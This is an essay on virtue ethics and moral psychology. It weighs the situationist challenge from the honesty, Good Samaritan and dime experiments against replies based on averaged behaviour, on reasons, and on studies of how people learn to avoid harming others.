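Virtues are supposed to appear in more than one kind of situation. In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. Some could copy from an answer key while marking their own tests. Others could exaggerate their scores in athletic contests or keep coins they had used in a puzzle.

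Hartshorne and May's *Studies in Deceit* (1928) found that a child who copied from an answer key once was likely to copy again on a similar test, but it was hard to predict from this whether the child would lie or steal. The correlation between one kind of test and another averaged only about 0.23, where 1 would mean that the tests ranked the children identically and 0 that the results were unrelated. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits, which children learn in specific situations, rather than a general trait. Roger Burton reanalysed their results in 1963 and found some evidence of a modest general tendency to be honest.

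Hartshorne and May came close to the identity claim, but their version gives little support to anyone who thinks virtues are habits. If Rosa's honesty consists of separate habits, her returning purses is weak evidence about whether she fills in her tax return honestly.

In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment with about forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk, either about jobs for seminary graduates or about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, report that 63% of those in no hurry offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, although with so few students even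 a large difference could have gone undetected.

Alice Isen and Paula Levin had published an even more striking result a year earlier, in which a trivial piece of luck seemed to make people much more likely to help a stranger. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, and then had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of each caller who came out. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

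The result of the dime experiment has not held up well. Isen and Levin later got a similar result using a letter left in the booth, but two other teams repeated the dropped-papers experiment in the 1970s and found no significant effect of the dime. The original experiment also had only 41 participants, which makes it weak evidence for a conclusion about human character.

### The argument against robust traits

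The American philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like these to criticise virtue ethics. Their position is called situationism, because it stresses how much people's situations affect what they do. Harman suggested that there may be no character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in, and that people believe in them because they overlook the influence of circumstances. Doris allowed that people have lasting traits, but thought most of these were narrow, such as being honest in examinations. The core of their argument concerns what Doris called robust traits:

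1. People with a robust trait, such as honesty or compassion, reliably act on it in many different situations, including difficult ones.
2. Experiments show that small changes in a situation greatly affect how most people act.
3. So most people do not have robust traits of this kind.
4. The virtues that Aristotle and his followers describe are robust traits.
5. So most people do not have those virtues.

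This argument is compatible with the existence of habits. Wood and her colleagues use "habit" to mean a narrow tendency that depends on familiar surroundings, so a situationist can agree that Rosa returns every purse she sees dropped in the street. The argument challenges the hope that practice with purses would give her a broader trait.

The second step relies on many more experiments than the three above. In one that Doris and Stich mention, 80% of passers-by helped an apparently injured man who had dropped some books, but only 15% did when a lawnmower was running nearby. They also cite Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks to a screaming victim because an experimenter politely told them to.

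Doris and Stich grant that everyone already knew circumstances affect behaviour. They are troubled by how slight the influences are compared with the moral failures. This makes their argument more than a reminder that people are weak, but the evidence is also most uneven on this point. Hurry and authority do not seem slight to the people under their influence. A dime does seem slight, but that is the result others could not reliably repeat.

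### Single acts and averages

The most useful reply from psychologists concerns how to measure consistency. In 2001 the American psychologist William Fleeson published studies in which students rated their own behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. A typical student varied a great deal, and might be outgoing at lunch but withdrawn by the evening. But each student's average for one half of the period closely matched their average for the other half. Peter Meindl, Fleeson and colleagues later reported stable differences between people in everyday moral behaviour, also based on self-reports.

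A standard formula in statistics shows why both findings can be true. If single acts correlate with one another at *r*, then the average of *n* acts should correlate with the average of *n* other acts at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between single acts, *r*, is 0.23, as Hartshorne and May found, then averages of ten acts should correlate at 0.75, and averages of 25 acts at 0.88. A teacher who knows how a child did on many tests of honesty can therefore predict fairly well how often the child will cheat over the coming year, though she can hardly predict what the child will do on a particular day.

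Fleeson's finding that people's average behaviour is stable is good evidence against the claim that people do not differ in character, but it is a weaker defence of virtue. Aristotle wanted the acts themselves to be reliable. A husband who is faithful only most of the time, for example, does not have the virtue of fidelity. People's ratings of their own moral behaviour may also be unreliable, since few people like to report that they have been mean.

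Other psychologists look for consistency in how people respond to particular kinds of situation. As Elden explains, someone may regularly stay calm under pressure at work but react strongly to any hint of rejection. Such a pattern belongs to the person and can last for years. It would explain why a child who never steals may lie whenever a friend is in trouble. It also suggests that character is more like a set of narrow dispositions, which is close to Doris's view.

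### What did the seminarians think they were doing?

Virtue ethicists also reply that psychologists counted acts and ignored reasons. Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that situationists misunderstand character, because on the traditional view a virtuous person is consistent in how she thinks about what to do, and this need not produce the same behaviour every time. Darley and Batson themselves suggested that some of the hurried students who didn't stop for the man in the doorway felt torn, because they were on their way to help an experimenter who was waiting for them.

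The reply works well for some of the children Hartshorne and May studied. A boy who lies to protect his friend but would never keep a stranger's coins may be acting consistently, from loyalty. His behavior looks inconsistent only if we assume that lying and stealing test the same trait.

It works less well for the seminarians, because a man groaning in a doorway may need help more urgently than a short talk needs to start. If nine out of ten hurried students judged otherwise, they lacked practical wisdom, at least that afternoon. Some of them may hardly have noticed the man, just as people near the lawnmower may hardly have noticed the one with the books. But virtue ethicists cannot rely much on that excuse, because they think that noticing such things is a large part of being compassionate.

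Doris and Stich list further ways to challenge the experiments. The researchers may have made methodological mistakes or set up situations too unlike ordinary life, and they rarely followed anyone for years to see how character develops. Each criticism applies to some of the studies. Doris and Stich reply that there are hundreds of relevant experiments or more, so a critic has to show that the whole pattern is misleading. Situationists likewise have to base their case on the whole pattern, not on a single experiment such as the telephone booth study.

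### Is virtue just rare?

A virtue ethicist can also accept that most people lack virtues and say that Aristotle never thought otherwise. He said that fear of punishment moves most people more than shame does. Nearly everyone in these experiments may have been continent, incontinent or something in between. But some people refused to keep giving shocks, and one in ten hurried seminarians stopped to help.

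Doris and Stich concede that no experiment could show virtue to be impossible. But they think defenders who reply that virtue is merely rare give up a great deal. Virtue ethicists have always offered advice about raising children, and it is unclear how useful that advice is if hardly anyone can follow it successfully. They have also claimed to describe real people better than Kantians and utilitarians do. Since the experiments are compatible with nobody being virtuous, Doris and Stich think virtue ethicists now need to provide evidence that somebody could be.

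Hursthouse holds that a fully morally motivated act has to come from a settled good character. If such characters are extremely rare, so are such acts. This makes it hard to give moral credit to people with flawed characters. Oskar Schindler, for example, was a womaniser and war profiteer who saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis, and it seems absurd to say that he was not morally motivated. Hursthouse can answer that most people's motives come close to the ideal without reaching it. Hurka can give Schindler credit more easily, because he thinks a single act can be generous whatever the person is usually like.

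Philosophers who care mainly about what people should aim at can more easily accept that virtue is rare. People don't give up on health because few are perfectly healthy. But doctors can prove that certain treatments make people healthier, whereas Doris and Stich complain that supporters of character education have little systematic evidence that one method improves behavior more than another. Writing more than a decade later, Elden thinks philosophers still rarely explain how repeated acts turn into a stable disposition.

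A good test of the acquisition claim would be slow and expensive. Researchers would have to assign some schools at random to a programme of moral practice, follow the pupils for years, and test them in situations unlike the ones they had practised in. For example, pupils who had practised returning lost pencils would also have to be more likely than other pupils to own up when a cash machine gave them too much money.

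### Learning not to harm

Some psychologists study how people learn to avoid wrong acts. Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed in 2013 that two kinds of learning lie behind moral judgement. In model-free learning, which resembles habit, people value an act according to how it has turned out before, and then repeat or avoid it. In model-based learning, which resembles planning, they learn how their surroundings work and use that knowledge to predict what each act will lead to. If roadworks close a man's usual route home, model-based learning lets him work out another, while a purely model-free learner would have to try each road to find out where it goes.

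Cushman and Crockett used the distinction to explain why many people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five others, even though more people would live. On this account, people have learned since childhood that pushing and hitting lead to tears and punishment, so the act itself now feels bad, whatever good it would do this time. People even find it distressing to pretend to shoot someone with a fake gun, although they know that nothing will happen. An obvious difficulty for the theory is that people can also learn that an act, such as poisoning someone, is harmful without ever having done it.

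Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested part of the theory with electric shocks. Participants chose between two pictures, each of which led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and to another about 30% of the time. In the zone they chose between two more pictures, and this second choice determined whether there was a shock. The chance of a shock changed gradually, so participants had to keep learning. The shocks were for themselves in some rounds and for a stranger in others, and each person actually received a tenth of the shocks at the end.

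The two kinds of learner behave differently after an unusual result. Suppose a woman picks a picture that normally leads to the blue zone, but this time it takes her to the yellow zone, where there is no shock. A model-free learner picks the same picture again because it led to no shock. A planner switches to the other picture because it usually leads to the yellow zone.

| What happened last time | Model-free learner | Planner |
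|---|---|---|
| Usual zone, no shock | Repeats the first choice | Repeats it |
| Usual zone, shock | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual zone, no shock | Repeats | Switches |
| Unusual zone, shock | Switches | Repeats |

Lockwood and her colleagues analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. Everyone's choices mixed model-free learning with planning. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (pure planning), people averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. Most of the difference came from what people did after a shock. If their choice had just hurt the stranger, they were more likely to avoid it next time, even when the shock had been bad luck. This suggests that people learn to avoid harming others in a somewhat more habit-like way than they learn to protect themselves.

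The difference is modest, and the other results only partly fit the theory. As Cushman and Crockett would expect, people who most firmly rejected harming one person to help several were also the most model-free when shocks threatened the stranger. But the theory also links model-free learning with a dislike of harmful acts as such, and planning with concern about how much suffering an act causes. Lockwood and her colleagues found no reliable evidence of the first link and, contrary to the second, the moral judgements of model-free learners depended more on how much the victim would suffer.

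People might also have planned less for the stranger because planning is hard work. Lockwood and her colleagues thought this unlikely, since people would then have been careless after every result, not only after a shock. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026) makes this explanation more plausible. In the study, 92 adults chose spaceships that flew to planets where aliens gave out points, which were worth money either to the player or to an anonymous stranger. Planning led to better results in this game, unlike in the one with shocks. People planned less for the stranger and learned more slowly by trial and error. They earned an average of 624 points for the stranger and 662 for themselves. The gap in planning was smaller among people who generally cared more about others' interests.

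The two studies do not contradict each other, because winning points for someone is different from sparing them pain. But they make it risky to say that people have a special, habit-like way of learning about morality. In some settings, people may simply make less effort for strangers.

Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder have studied whether people can learn how to decide, as well as what to do. They gave people a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, participants saw its outcome. In later dilemmas, they relied more on whichever approach they had seen turn out well. This learning also affected their decisions about giving money to charity. So even a person's general approach to moral questions may depend partly on how earlier choices happened to turn out.

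### Why these findings do not pick a winner

The American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues that this research favours consequentialism over duty-based ethics. He compares automatic moral reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary pictures and badly in unusual light. If people object to pushing the man off the footbridge only because pushing has usually ended badly, perhaps they should ignore that feeling when pushing would save lives.

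The camera analogy gives us good reason to distrust strong feelings about bizarre cases, but little reason to reject duties. Kant did not base the duty to respect other people on a feeling of aversion, and a deontologist can object to killing the man on the footbridge after careful thought. Planning can also take duties into account. A planner needs to know what to achieve or avoid, and that can include "I break no promises" as easily as "nobody gets a shock". Lockwood and her colleagues gave their participants a task in which only shocks mattered, so their findings cannot show that only outcomes matter in morality.

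Consequentialists need not think that planning is always better than habit, since Rosa did more good by keeping her hundred promises from habit than Colin did by calculating. Mill would probably have been relieved to read that people learn to avoid harming others the way they learn habits.

Maier, Cheung and Lieder's participants could learn from outcomes only because they could already tell which outcomes were better. In a town where people keep what they find, a boy who pockets a lost purse gets money and praise, and by the usual process of learning he will do it again. A psychologist could explain how he acquired the habit, but that explanation would not establish whether the habit was good.
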